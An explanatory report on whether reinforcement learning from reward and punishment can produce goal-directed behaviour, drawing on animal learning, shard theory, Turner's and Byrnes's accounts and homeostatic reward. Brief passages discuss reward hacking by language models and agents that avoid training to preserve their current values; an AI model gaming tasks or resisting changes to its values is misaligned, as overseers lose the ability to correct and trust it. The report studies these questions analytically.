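# Can Goal-Directed Behaviour Be Bootstrapped by Reinforcement Learning from Reward and Punishment?

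## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from a signal that scores their results. According to one account, people and other animals develop goals through this kind of learning, because some activities reliably bring reward and others punishment. If this account is right, an artificial agent built on a deep neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers) might acquire goals in the same way. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this question, often using the same words with different meanings.

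Suppose a six-year-old girl's parents praise her when she practises the violin, and she practises more. At sixteen she practises for hours in an empty house and wants to become a musician. We can't tell from her behaviour what the praise contributed. Playing well may have become attractive in its own right because she associated it with praise. The praise may only have kept her practising long enough to discover a pleasure in playing that had nothing to do with her parents. Or it may have made no difference, and she has wanted to be a musician since she heard a concert at ten.

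Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work, and his examples include praise, a pleasant touch and a large win of money. Primary rewards, such as sugar for a hungry animal, need no prior learning, while others become rewarding by association with primary ones. Rolls estimates that there are around 100 primary rewards and punishers, each with its own genetic basis. His definition is too broad for the present question, because it makes a musical career a reward as soon as the girl works for it, and the statement that goals come from reward becomes true by definition. The narrower usage in computer science leaves the question open. There, reward and punishment are the positive and negative values of the signal that drives learning, whether or not anyone feels them as pleasure or pain.

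### Reinforcement learning in outline

The formal theory divides experience into steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which is the information it has about its situation. It takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. In software, a programmer writes the rule that sets these numbers. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nothing in nature provides such numbers, so where an animal's reward comes from is a separate problem.

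Many actions matter mainly for what they lead to, so the theory scores behaviour by its return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here G is the return, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives a reward or punishment less weight the later it comes, which is called discounting. With γ at 0.9, the eleventh reward counts for about 35% of its size. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's learned estimate of the return from that state onwards. A state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value if reward usually follows it.

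Agents correct their estimates with the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the agent moves from state s to state s′ ("s prime"), it receives a reward r. V(s) is its estimate of future reward from the old state, and γV(s′) is its estimate from the new state, discounted by one step. The error δ (delta) is r + γV(s′) − V(s). If δ is positive, the agent raises V(s) by a fraction of δ and, in many algorithms, becomes more likely to repeat the action. A negative δ has the opposite effect.

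Suppose the girl opens her violin case, plays her piece and then hears praise worth 1, after which the session ends. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half of δ. On the first day, the step from the open case to playing gives δ = 0, because playing has no value yet. The praise is unexpected, so δ is then 1 and the value of playing rises to 0.5. On the second day, the first step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the open case rises to 0.225, although nobody has praised her at that moment. After many days, playing is worth 1 and the open case 0.9, and the praise produces no error because she fully expects it. If her parents then stay silent after she plays, δ is −1.

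An agent that stores only such values, or only tendencies to act, is model-free, meaning that it does not represent what an action leads to. A model-based agent predicts the outcomes of actions and weighs what those outcomes are worth now. Juechems and Summerfield describe model-based choice as a search through a tree of possible future states and actions. The search may abandon a branch with no expected reward, and it ends by picking the path with the highest return. The two kinds of agent respond differently when circumstances change. If the girl practises only for praise, chooses by a model and hears that her parents will be away for a month, she can work out that no praise will come, and she stops that evening. A model-free learner would open the case as before, and would lose the tendency only gradually, as repeated evenings without praise produced negative errors.

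### Goals and habits

A goal is a represented outcome that an agent acts to bring about. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* likewise requires that the agent select its behaviour using an internal representation of the outcome it desires. *GOALIATH* reviews two criteria, proposed by the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, for testing whether behaviour is goal-directed. The belief criterion requires the agent to show knowledge of how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to show some sort of wanting for that outcome. Neither requires awareness. Similarly, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) holds that the agent must combine knowledge of what an action causes with the value of what it causes. Goal-directed action therefore depends on both what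 the agent expects the action to cause and how much it now wants that outcome.

A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, a paper on babies and robots, gives an example of the contrast between habit and goal-directed action. A baby in a play gym touches a bell and hears a nice sound. Later she touches the bell again. Her reach would look the same to an onlooker whether she had the sound in mind and reached in order to hear it, or needed to see the bell before reaching.

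The same action can also change from one kind to the other. According to Rolls, early in training an animal that has eaten its fill of a food stops working for it, but after long practice it keeps responding even though it no longer wants the food. In a test called outcome devaluation, experimenters make an outcome less wanted and check whether the animal acts less before it earns the outcome again. They withhold the reward during the test because, as Griffiths and colleagues explain, the animal could otherwise learn on the spot that its action now leads to something it does not want, and a drop in responding would not be evidence of foresight. A second test, contingency degradation, addresses the belief criterion. The experimenter gives the outcome for free, so that it is just as likely whether or not the animal acts. An animal that tracks what its action causes will then act less.

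Without such tests, purposeful-looking behaviour is weak evidence of a goal. A hungry animal running to its food looks purposeful, but it may keep running even when that stops it from reaching the food. Hershberger put 40 hungry four-day-old chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup from which they had learned to eat. The cup receded when a chick ran towards it, and the chick could reach it only by walking the other way. The chicks mostly kept chasing the cup, and got the food only about 30% of the time. Their running alone doesn't settle whether they were pursuing a goal, because they may have wrongly believed that approach works, and succeeding three times in ten may have been enough to sustain that belief.

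Even behaviour that looks like planning raises the same doubt. *What can associative learning do for planning?* used a simple learning model to simulate two well-known studies of apparent planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. In the model, some stimuli have a genetically fixed value, other states gain value by leading to those stimuli, and the simulated animal chooses the option with the highest estimated value. The simulations reproduced the key patterns in both studies, so the published results don't rule out that apes and ravens learn this way, though the simulations don't prove that they do.

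### Two senses of bootstrapping, and three claims

In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means updating one estimate from other estimates. In the violin example, the open case could gain value from the estimated value of playing before the praise came. In this report's title, the word means acquiring goals after starting with none. Technical bootstrapping may help with this, because it passes value back from a primary reward to events long before it. But assigning a value to a violin case does not yet make it an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about. Bootstrapping goals also requires some reward signal to be in place first, so it does not start from nothing.

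The weak claim is that reward is necessary, so a learner without any reward signal forms no new goals. The strong claim is that reward is sufficient, so a general learner given reward and punishment will form goals. Neither claim implies the other. For example, praise might have been indispensable to the young violinist and still have produced only a habit of opening the case at six o'clock.

A middle claim is that reward is enough when the learner also has a learned model of the world. Rolls's account of learning roughly fits this claim. An animal first learns that the sight of something predicts a primary reward, and then learns which action obtains it. The definition of goal-directed action also favours the middle claim. If such action depends on expecting what the action will cause, a purely model-free learner cannot perform it, however much reward the learner collects. Defenders of the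 strong claim must therefore argue that training on reward alone leads the learner to build a model. If the model has to come from somewhere else, the middle claim is correct.

The weak claim has a different problem, because it can become too easy to defend. Researchers also recognise intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, for example for novelty, progress or reaching a goal it has set. If defenders of the claim can postulate an intrinsic reward behind every goal, they will never meet a counterexample. The claim has content only where researchers can identify the reward independently of the goal it supposedly produced.

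An agent's goal might also shape what it finds rewarding. Standard reinforcement learning separates the description of the world from the reward function, which specifies what is desirable in it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes an alternative in which both arise together from the agent's goal. On this view, a musician hears a sour note as a distinct and unpleasant event because they already want to play well. Reward could then help the agent pursue the goal, but it could not fully explain how the goal began.

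### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, a well-known thesis in the field, sounds much like the strong claim. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The field uses "goal" in two ways, which *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) contrasts. In the formal use, the goal is to maximise return. In the everyday use, the only one that matches a represented outcome, a goal is an accomplishment such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator.

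Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and ask when some reward function would rank behaviour in the same order as the preferences do. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
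- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers violin lessons to piano lessons also prefers a coin toss between violin lessons and a bicycle to a coin toss between piano lessons and a bicycle.
- Continuity: for a best, a middle and a worst prospect, some gamble between best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four already guarantee a reward of a sort. One can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the whole history. But to compute it an agent may have to remember everything that has ever happened to it. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends on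 that step alone. A violinist who wants to win a competition after fair practice, but would rather lose after cheating, breaks the condition, since no such factor can turn a preference round. Their theorem states that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a step t followed by a history h is the reward for t plus the discounted utility of h. The first two terms of the prediction error have the same form.

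The conditions exclude some goals that people seem to have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparability or incommensurability. For example, it cannot encode the goals of a person who cannot rank loyalty to a friend against a place in an orchestra but is not indifferent between them.

The hypothesis bears only indirectly on the strong claim. The theorem starts from preferences that are already formed, whether they belong to the agent or to a designer who has a purpose in mind for it, and derives a reward that matches them. It does not show that a learner given this reward would come to hold the goal. If the hypothesis failed for some goal, no reward of this form could specify that goal exactly. This would count against the most ambitious version of the strong claim, that reward can instil any goal. It would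 not count against the modest version, that reward can give rise to some goals, since a learner may end up pursuing something other than what its reward encoded. The hypothesis does not support the weak claim, because an observer can describe the violinist as if she maximised some reward even if no reward signal made her what she is.

The "reward is enough" hypothesis of Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton is closer to the strong claim. It holds that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to them and disputes that one number can represent everything an intelligent agent has to balance. Even if one number could, someone would still have to show that these abilities include having goals in the everyday sense.

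### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical argument, such as the theorem on rewards, can show that a claim is coherent or that it rests on a hidden assumption, but showing how an actual creature acquired its goals requires evidence from particular cases. A single goal that formed without reward would refute the weak claim. Such a case is hard to confirm, because an experimenter who withholds food and praise still cannot rule out a reward that the learner generates internally. Evidence for the strong claim would require a learner that starts without goals, has reward as its only possible source of them, and then passes a test such as devaluation.

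No animal meets the first of these requirements, since a rat arrives in the laboratory with hunger, fear and a good deal of earlier learning. But animal experiments let the experimenter control what reward follows an action, how long training lasts and how much the animal values the outcome on the day of the test. The experimenter can then find out whether reward has produced a goal-directed action or a habit. Unlike a rat, a person can be given a goal in a sentence, so experiments with people can test whether reaching that goal then works as a reward, and thus the direction of influence between goals and reward. Field studies and questionnaires about procrastination and enjoyment follow people through months of ordinary life, but they do not clearly separate cause from effect. A student who enjoys a subject may work at it because of the enjoyment, or may enjoy it because the work is going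 well.

Simulated agents come closest to starting without goals. A researcher can begin with random settings, choose the reward and inspect what forms, so a success would prove that reward can be enough for that learner in that simulated world. How far the result applies to children is a separate question, and the success may be partly due to how the learner and its world were designed. Language models are less suited to testing the strong claim, because before any training on reward they have already learned from an enormous amount of text written by people with goals. Researchers can still compare a model before and after that training to see what reward adds. Proposed agent designs that nobody has built and tested can only make it plausible that their parts would be enough.

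## How reward and punishment could build a goal, step by step

According to the reward-first account, a goal begins with a primary reward, such as food for a hungry animal. Value spreads back from the food to the cues and actions that come before it. Meanwhile, the animal learns a model of what leads to what. When it can predict that an action will lead to food, and takes it for that reason, food has become its goal.

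### Value spreading back from food

Suppose a learner passes through three places, A, B and C, and then finds food, which brings the only reward, 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, each correction is half the prediction error, and all values start at 0. The learner corrects the value of each place as it leaves that place, so it corrects A first, then B, then C.

On the first trip, leaving A and B produces no error, because the places after them have no value yet. Leaving C brings the food, so δ is 1 and the value of C rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the error on leaving B is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so B rises to 0.225. C rises to 0.75. A stays at 0, because B still had a value of 0 when the learner left A. On the third trip, the error on leaving A is 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = 0.2025, so A rises to about 0.10. The error on leaving B is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, so B rises to 0.45. C rises to 0.875.

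| After trip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves back one place per trip. The values stop changing when every error is zero, which happens when C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 × 1 and A is worth 0.9 × 0.9. These values can also guide action. If the learner comes to a fork between B and a blind alley worth 0, it will tend to choose B, even though no food is in sight.

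### When the food goes bad

Now suppose the values have reached their limits. The learner eats the same food somewhere else and gets sick, so the food is now worth nothing to it. Before each trip, it can enter the chain at A or drink water, which has a stored value of 0.3.

A learner that has only stored values enters the chain, because A's value of 0.81 is higher than the water's 0.3. Getting sick did not change the values of A, B and C, because the learner was in none of those places at the time. The first useless trip lowers only C, from 1 to 0.5. The second lowers B to 0.675. A starts to fall on the third trip and drops below the value of the water on the sixth.

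A learner with a model can predict each step from A to the food. It finds that the outcome is worth 0 and drinks the water instead, without making a single trip. This works only if the learner knows that the food is now worthless and its search reaches the food. If it looked only one step ahead and then used the stored value of B, it would calculate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and set off like the other learner.

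Only the learner that searches as far as the food passes the devaluation test, so only it has food as a goal in the sense used here. Reward gave the food its original worth. But the learner could have found out that C follows B without reward, by watching which place comes next and correcting its prediction when it was wrong. The example therefore fits the middle claim, that reward is enough for a learner with a model.

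### Punishment and avoidance

The same arithmetic works for punishment. If C leads to an electric shock worth −1, the values of A, B and C approach −0.81, −0.9 and −1. If the experimenter then opens a door at A to a safe room worth 0, the error when the learner leaves through it is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.81) = 0.81. This positive error strengthens the tendency to use the door, even though the learner has received no reward and has only escaped a shock it expected.

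As the escapes continue, the learner stops predicting a shock at A, and A's value climbs back towards 0. The errors shrink, but in many algorithms the tendency to use the door remains. Because the learner no longer visits C, if the experimenter disconnects the shock, it never finds out. But in the food example, every trip that yields no food gives the learner new evidence. So in this simple setting, avoidance can persist longer than reward-seeking after the reason for it is gone.

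A learner with a model can also represent the outcome it wants to prevent. A child who has touched a hot stove can think of touching it as bad and use what she knows about the kitchen to stay clear of it. She then has the goal of not being burnt. But punishment can teach the wrong lesson. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, suggests that he may have acquired a narrow aversion to taking COVID tests, because he once tested positive and realised he would have to isolate alone. The test had not made him ill, but it came just before the bad news.

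### Shard theory

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions or thoughts a reward should strengthen. It is central to shard theory, which Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 as an account of human values in general. Udell's *Shard Theory* describes it as a research programme on how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it ends up with, in both people and artificial agents. In its interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) likewise presents it as a way of looking for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

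The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out more or less random, so the genes do not write concepts such as "juice" into it.
- The brain learns to predict its own sensory input, which gives it a model of the world.
- The brain also does reinforcement learning, and innate circuits supply the rewards.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar activates an innate reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the brain activity that led to the taste, such as the activity behind reaching for the juice. The baby then becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. This learned tendency is a shard, an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that particular contexts activate. The baby will have other shards, perhaps one for playing with toys and one for interacting with adults. If she turns back and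 forth between her bottle and an interesting visitor, one shard may be drawing her to the bottle and another to the visitor.

At first the juice shard may be little more than a reflex, but according to the theory, most shards come to be about things in the learner's model of the world. The shard's target then changes from the sensation of sweetness to the juice itself. The shard can also influence planning. If remembering a drink has often led the baby to a plan that got her more juice, reward will strengthen the tendency to remember it at useful moments. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, extends the idea to friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

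This process depends on credit going to roughly the right thoughts. A crude rule might strengthen everything that was active in the seconds before the juice, including a glance at a lamp. Over many drinks, the reaching would gain more than the glance, because it comes before the juice more regularly. Turner thinks sophisticated credit assignment probably bootstraps from a crude version that genes provide. For instance, a child who happens to look back at what worked may get more reward as a result, which would strengthen the habit of looking back.

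How this happens in detail is an open problem for the theory. Udell admits it has no tidy explanation of why people get better at assigning credit as they grow older. An adult may realise years later that a decision was a mistake and learn from it without any new punishment. It is hard to see how an innate circuit that responds to sugar or pain could produce this learning.

### Why a learner might not want reward itself

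Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that learners trained by reward do not generally end up wanting reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would rather receive the reward signal without eating a pizza than eat the pizza without the signal.

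Turner asks the reader to imagine going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. None of these thoughts was about reward, so credit assignment doesn't strengthen a desire for reward. Someone who had gone in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could move towards becoming a reward optimizer. Turner accepts this can happen, but sees no reason to expect it by default.

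He makes the same argument about an artificial agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the agent later discovers what the button does, training will already have taught it to notice rubbish and put it away, and pressing the button would not get any rubbish into the bin. The agent might also foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about and make it stop tidying, which would give an agent that cares about tidying a reason not to press it.

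Turner argues that selecting agents for the reward they collect need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always goes with the reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing creatures that try to maximise that spread.

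Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner discusses value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states before it, as in the chain above. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually be passed back to the learner's home, and the learner would travel to get it. But such guarantees assume that the learner tries everything, and a real learner that did so would soon die. A person who has never taken the drug has not learned its value from experience, and can decide not to try it.

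Turner acknowledges some of his argument's limits. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Human planning is outside that setting. He also corrected his earlier claim that this training strengthens whatever computations came before the reward, which is not generally true. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The pizza story, in which particular thoughts grow stronger, therefore only loosely describes what happens inside a network.

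He also concedes that people are usually motivated in part by experience. He thinks most people offered a choice between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This seems to conflict with the claim that learners come to want the pizza, though pleasure may not be the same as the reward signal. De Font Reaulx proposes a position between the two in lecture slides from 2026. On this view, reward signals are evidence about a more basic quantity of value, which the mind represents and tries to increase. The mind then has a single target, which is this value rather than the reward signal.

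Other objections concern the training itself. As tasks become more varied, fewer things always accompany reward, so an agent that pursues a substitute, such as red objects, will more often earn less reward than one that pursues reward directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do have reward as their target. Model-free training could also produce a network that does its own model-based learning internally, in which case knowing the training method would not be enough to tell what the network seeks. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward before their reinforcement learning starts, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. In *2025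 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he argues that models which find unintended ways to pass a task do not refute him, because passing a task by a trick is not the same as seeking the reward signal.

### Byrnes's account of motivation

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that might work like a brain, treats planning as central. In his account, a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem runs mostly innate circuits. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts without knowledge and learns over a lifetime.

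He describes the whole as a form of actor-critic learning, in which one part proposes what to do and another judges it. The cortex is the actor and also holds the model of the world. It produces thoughts, such as a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up. The critic is a learned predictor that estimates how good each thought is. Perhaps hundreds of similar predictors estimate other things, such as whether the thought will lead to salivation or a sweet taste. The innate circuits can respond to this fixed list of predictions, even though they could not interpret a thought about a bakery.

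The circuits then give the thought an overall valence. This is usually the critic's estimate, but the circuits can override it, for example when they detect pain. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and may become an action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. When someone thinks of opening the window, valence determines whether they get up. Valence is different from pleasure. Going upstairs for a sweater may be unpleasant, but the thought of getting it can have positive valence because it includes being warm afterwards.

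Byrnes's main example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before his first bite, he already had concepts of cakes and of eating them, which he had learned mostly by predicting what he would see, hear and feel. The taste triggered stronger innate reactions than his brain had predicted. This error updated the brain's predictors, so the thought of eating this cake now had high valence. A fixed response to certain tastes thus became linked to a concept that genes could not have specified.

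The wish becomes a plan through a series of thoughts. An idle thought about the cake often comes before a thought about how to get one, which often comes before a workable plan, and so on until the fork is near the mouth. Value spreads back along this series much as it spread from C to A. If A is the idle thought, B the plan and C the raised fork, each step forward raises the valence, from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1. The brain tends to keep the thought with the higher valence, so it moves from daydreaming to ordering the cake. Byrnes believes that people learn this general pattern very early in life and can then apply it to a new cake at once, without repeating the sequence many times.

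In January 2026 Byrnes revised this part of the account after a reader raised a problem. Vividly imagining the cake may activate the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map does, but looking up the machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. If valence depended only on how active the concept was, people would fantasise about cake and never go out to buy it. Byrnes now leaves open how the brain distinguishes a workable plan from a fantasy. He argues that some signal must do so, since people can tell the two apart, and that the predictors can learn to use it. He suggests that people still fantasise because fantasies sometimes lead to plans and can be rewarding in themselves. He says he has no rigorous model of this step, although it is where a valued concept becomes a goal that someone acts on.

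His account also explains how people act against a present feeling. Someone with nausea may know that they would enjoy a cake next week, but the thought of ordering it feels bad now. They may order it anyway because the learned value of the cake is high enough. They may also think of themselves as a person with foresight, and that thought can have a higher valence.

### Where the accounts disagree

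Although they use different terms, Byrnes, Pope and Turner all think that genes supply rewards, learning algorithms and a few fixed reactions, and that experience supplies the concepts. In Byrnes's example of disgust, the facial expression is innate, but people learn the concept of disgust and most of what disgusts them.

The accounts differ on how reinforcement acts on a person's thoughts. Udell finds it hard to explain how quiet reflection could change anyone's values, since the innate circuits cannot detect what a person is thinking. A commenter on his essay replied that reflection does involve reinforcement, drawing on Byrnes's idea of predictors that score every thought. Someone who thinks back over a decision may eventually have a thought that makes the mistake clear, and that thought's score can then change what they have learned. But the score carries little information. The circuit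 for salivation receives the same prediction whether the person is reading a menu or remembering a meal, so it is unclear how the genes could attach a reward to something as abstract as being deceived.

Researchers also disagree about where planning comes from. In Byrnes's account, the brain plans by searching through thoughts with a learned model. According to *Social agency*, a post critical of both accounts, shard theorists seem to believe that a general ability to plan bootstraps from planning simple movements. The post expresses doubt that this happens in people and suggests that, in the cake example, Byrnes may simply have learned from others that people who think about food order it. He would phone the bakery either way, so it would help to see what he did if every bakery had closed. A learned routine would give him nothing to do next, while a planner with a model could look for a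 recipe.

Byrnes is more cautious than Turner, who argues that a learner generally won't seek reward. Byrnes says only that it won't necessarily do so. He thinks early experience may leave the learner wanting the task, the reward or both. If it wants the task and is clever enough, it may deliberately avoid situations that would change what it wants, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

### Whether the accounts could fit any outcome

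A critic may object that these accounts can explain any behaviour once it has happened. For example, a proponent of shard theory can explain a girl's violin practice by a shard that formed when her parents praised her, or explain her giving it up by another shard that was stronger. Shard theory is especially open to this objection because it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a brain or a network.

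Turner replies that the theory does rule some things out, because a shard should become active in situations like those in which reward formed it. People have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which the theory can explain by the rewards they once received for deferring to authority. It also predicts that they would not become especially obedient near a chihuahua, unless something in their past explained it. This constraint is real but weak, because most theories of learning would also predict more obedience to the man than to the dog, and nobody recorded the earlier rewards that are supposed to explain the obedience.

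Another example has the same weakness. A student turns down a leading law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. A shard theorist can say that her other shards are preventing the selfish one from growing. But any agent that wants to keep its present values would have the same reason to refuse, even one with a single consistent set of preferences and no shards.

Byrnes faces a version of the objection too. He holds that all human goals come ultimately from innate circuits, but admits he doesn't know which circuits explain why he sometimes dances in front of a mirror. He also says it should seem almost tautological that people do something exactly when the thought of it has positive valence. If someone does a hated chore, the thought of getting it over with must have been attractive enough, so no behaviour could contradict the claim. Byrnes replies that his claim about the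 brain could still be wrong, because there may be no single signal that decides whether a thought persists. He identifies this signal with the activity of a group of dopamine neurons in very simple animals, and thinks this is still roughly true of mammals. Evidence about such neurons could therefore count against his claim.

To test the larger claim, a researcher would have to record the rewards first and then predict the goal. Shard theorists expect the order of experience to matter a great deal. Suppose two identical learners can find either juice or a toy, which are equally rewarding, and one finds the juice first while the other finds the toy first. If each learner usually repeats whatever has already been rewarded, the first may come to seek juice and the second the toy. Researchers can run this comparison with artificial networks. If the order made no difference across many such pairs,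 that would count against shard theory. A difference would only partly support the theory, because any learner that explores too little can get stuck on the first reward it finds.

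## Arguments that goals need more than reward

Byrnes, Pope and Turner all start from innate circuits that already supply rewards. Some critics ask what makes anything rewarding in the first place. Others argue that people get goals by reflecting, copying one another or committing to a plan, and that a history of reward does not explain this.

### The reward paradox

Juechems and Summerfield describe a problem that they call the reward paradox:

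- Reinforcement learning requires a number that scores the result of each action.
- The world provides only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace.
- The animal must therefore work out for itself what each sensation is worth.

A program learning to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* receives every change in the score through a dedicated channel. A human player has to look at the score and care about it, and an animal in a forest has no score.

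Defenders of reward-first accounts reply that evolution solved the problem by building circuits that turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger but doubt that it covers everything, because a thing's worth depends on the condition of whoever gets it. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A defender can treat hunger as part of the state, as if it were a fact about the surroundings, but Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to accept for moods and moral attitudes.

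Their objection is not decisive, since the formal theory only requires the state to contain the information the learner uses, and some of that information can come from inside the learner. The paradox shows that an animal needs some way of scoring its sensations, but not that it needs a goal to do so.

### Reward as a shrinking distance

Juechems and Summerfield's own answer starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature close to desired levels, or set points. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent measures how far its internal state is from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it shortens that distance:

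reward = distance before − distance after

With two needs, the distance is √(food need² + water need²). An animal 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water is at distance √(9 + 16) = 5. The table shows what different offers are worth to animals with different needs.

| Need for food, water | Offer | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 1 water | 5 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
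| 3, 4 | 1 food | 5 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| 3, 0 | 1 water | 3 | 3.16 | −0.16 |
| 4, 4 | 1 food and 1 water | 5.66 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| 4, 4 | 2 food | 5.66 | 4.47 | 1.18 |

The same drink is a reward for a thirsty animal and a mild punishment for one that has had enough, because it pushes that animal past its set point. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty gains more from a mixture of food and water than from the same amount of food alone. Waiting can also be a punishment. If the thirsty animal rests while its need for water grows from 4 to 5, its distance from its set point rises from 5 to 5.83, so the reward is −0.83.

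The formula also explains why each further drink is worth less. If the animal with needs of 3 and 4 takes four units of water in a row, the successive units are worth 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16, because its hunger remains and makes up a growing share of the distance. If it needed only water, each unit would be worth 1, and the reward would equal the amount of water.

According to Juechems and Summerfield, laboratory researchers often make an animal thirsty, offer it only water and end the session when it is no longer thirsty enough to work. Such an experiment cannot distinguish homeostatic reward from a fixed reward for each drop.

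Other evidence limits the theory. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behaviour, whatever the current set point. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes the psychologist Harry Harlow's observation that monkeys kept playing with mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Some researchers responded by adding drives to explore and manipulate things. But they could add such a drive for any activity, just as defenders of the weak claim could propose an intrinsic reward behind any goal.

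### Whether set points are already goals

An innate set point for water gives an animal a standard for evaluating what happens to it. But the animal may still press a lever out of habit, without representing water as the result of pressing it, so the set point is not itself a goal.

Juechems and Summerfield also propose that people learn set points for things such as money, health and moral worth. In their example, a high school student decides to become a lawyer, so she studies for her exams to get into law school, which affects how often she sees her friends. On this view, her goal of becoming a lawyer creates rewards, since each step towards it brings her closer to it. Experiments can test whether goals create rewards in this way.

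They argue that choosing the goal first also makes planning manageable, because the student could never compare every possible future by its total reward. But a planner can search a few steps ahead and use stored values to estimate the reward after that, so the difficulty of the search does not prove that goals come first.

The student still needs some reason to choose law. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their theory becomes circular here. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is only progress towards a goal, neither can explain the other. They suggest that simple needs lead to simple goals, which then require more complex ones. A thirsty villager who wants water may come to want a well, and then the money to dig it. This is close to the reward-first account, with thirst supplying the original reward. They also mention the influence of friends and advertising,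 but say that they do not know how people compute goals.

### The circularity argument

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* uses a similar difficulty to argue against value-based accounts of goal selection. If an agent's goals determine what it values, its values cannot select its goals, because it would need a goal before it could judge which goal to adopt. One could add a higher standard, such as weighing a goal's benefits against the mental effort it demands. But one must then explain why the agent has that standard, and appealing to a still higher one raises the same question.

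Like the theorem on the reward hypothesis, the paper's alternative treats a goal as a preference ordering over sequences of actions and observations, which the paper calls experiences. Since an agent cannot be sure what will happen, the ordering applies to probability distributions over these sequences. Distributions with equal rank form a single telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose. Suppose someone can walk to a park by six routes. If they only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass their favourite café form one telic state and the others form another. The goal determines both how they group the routes and which group they prefer.

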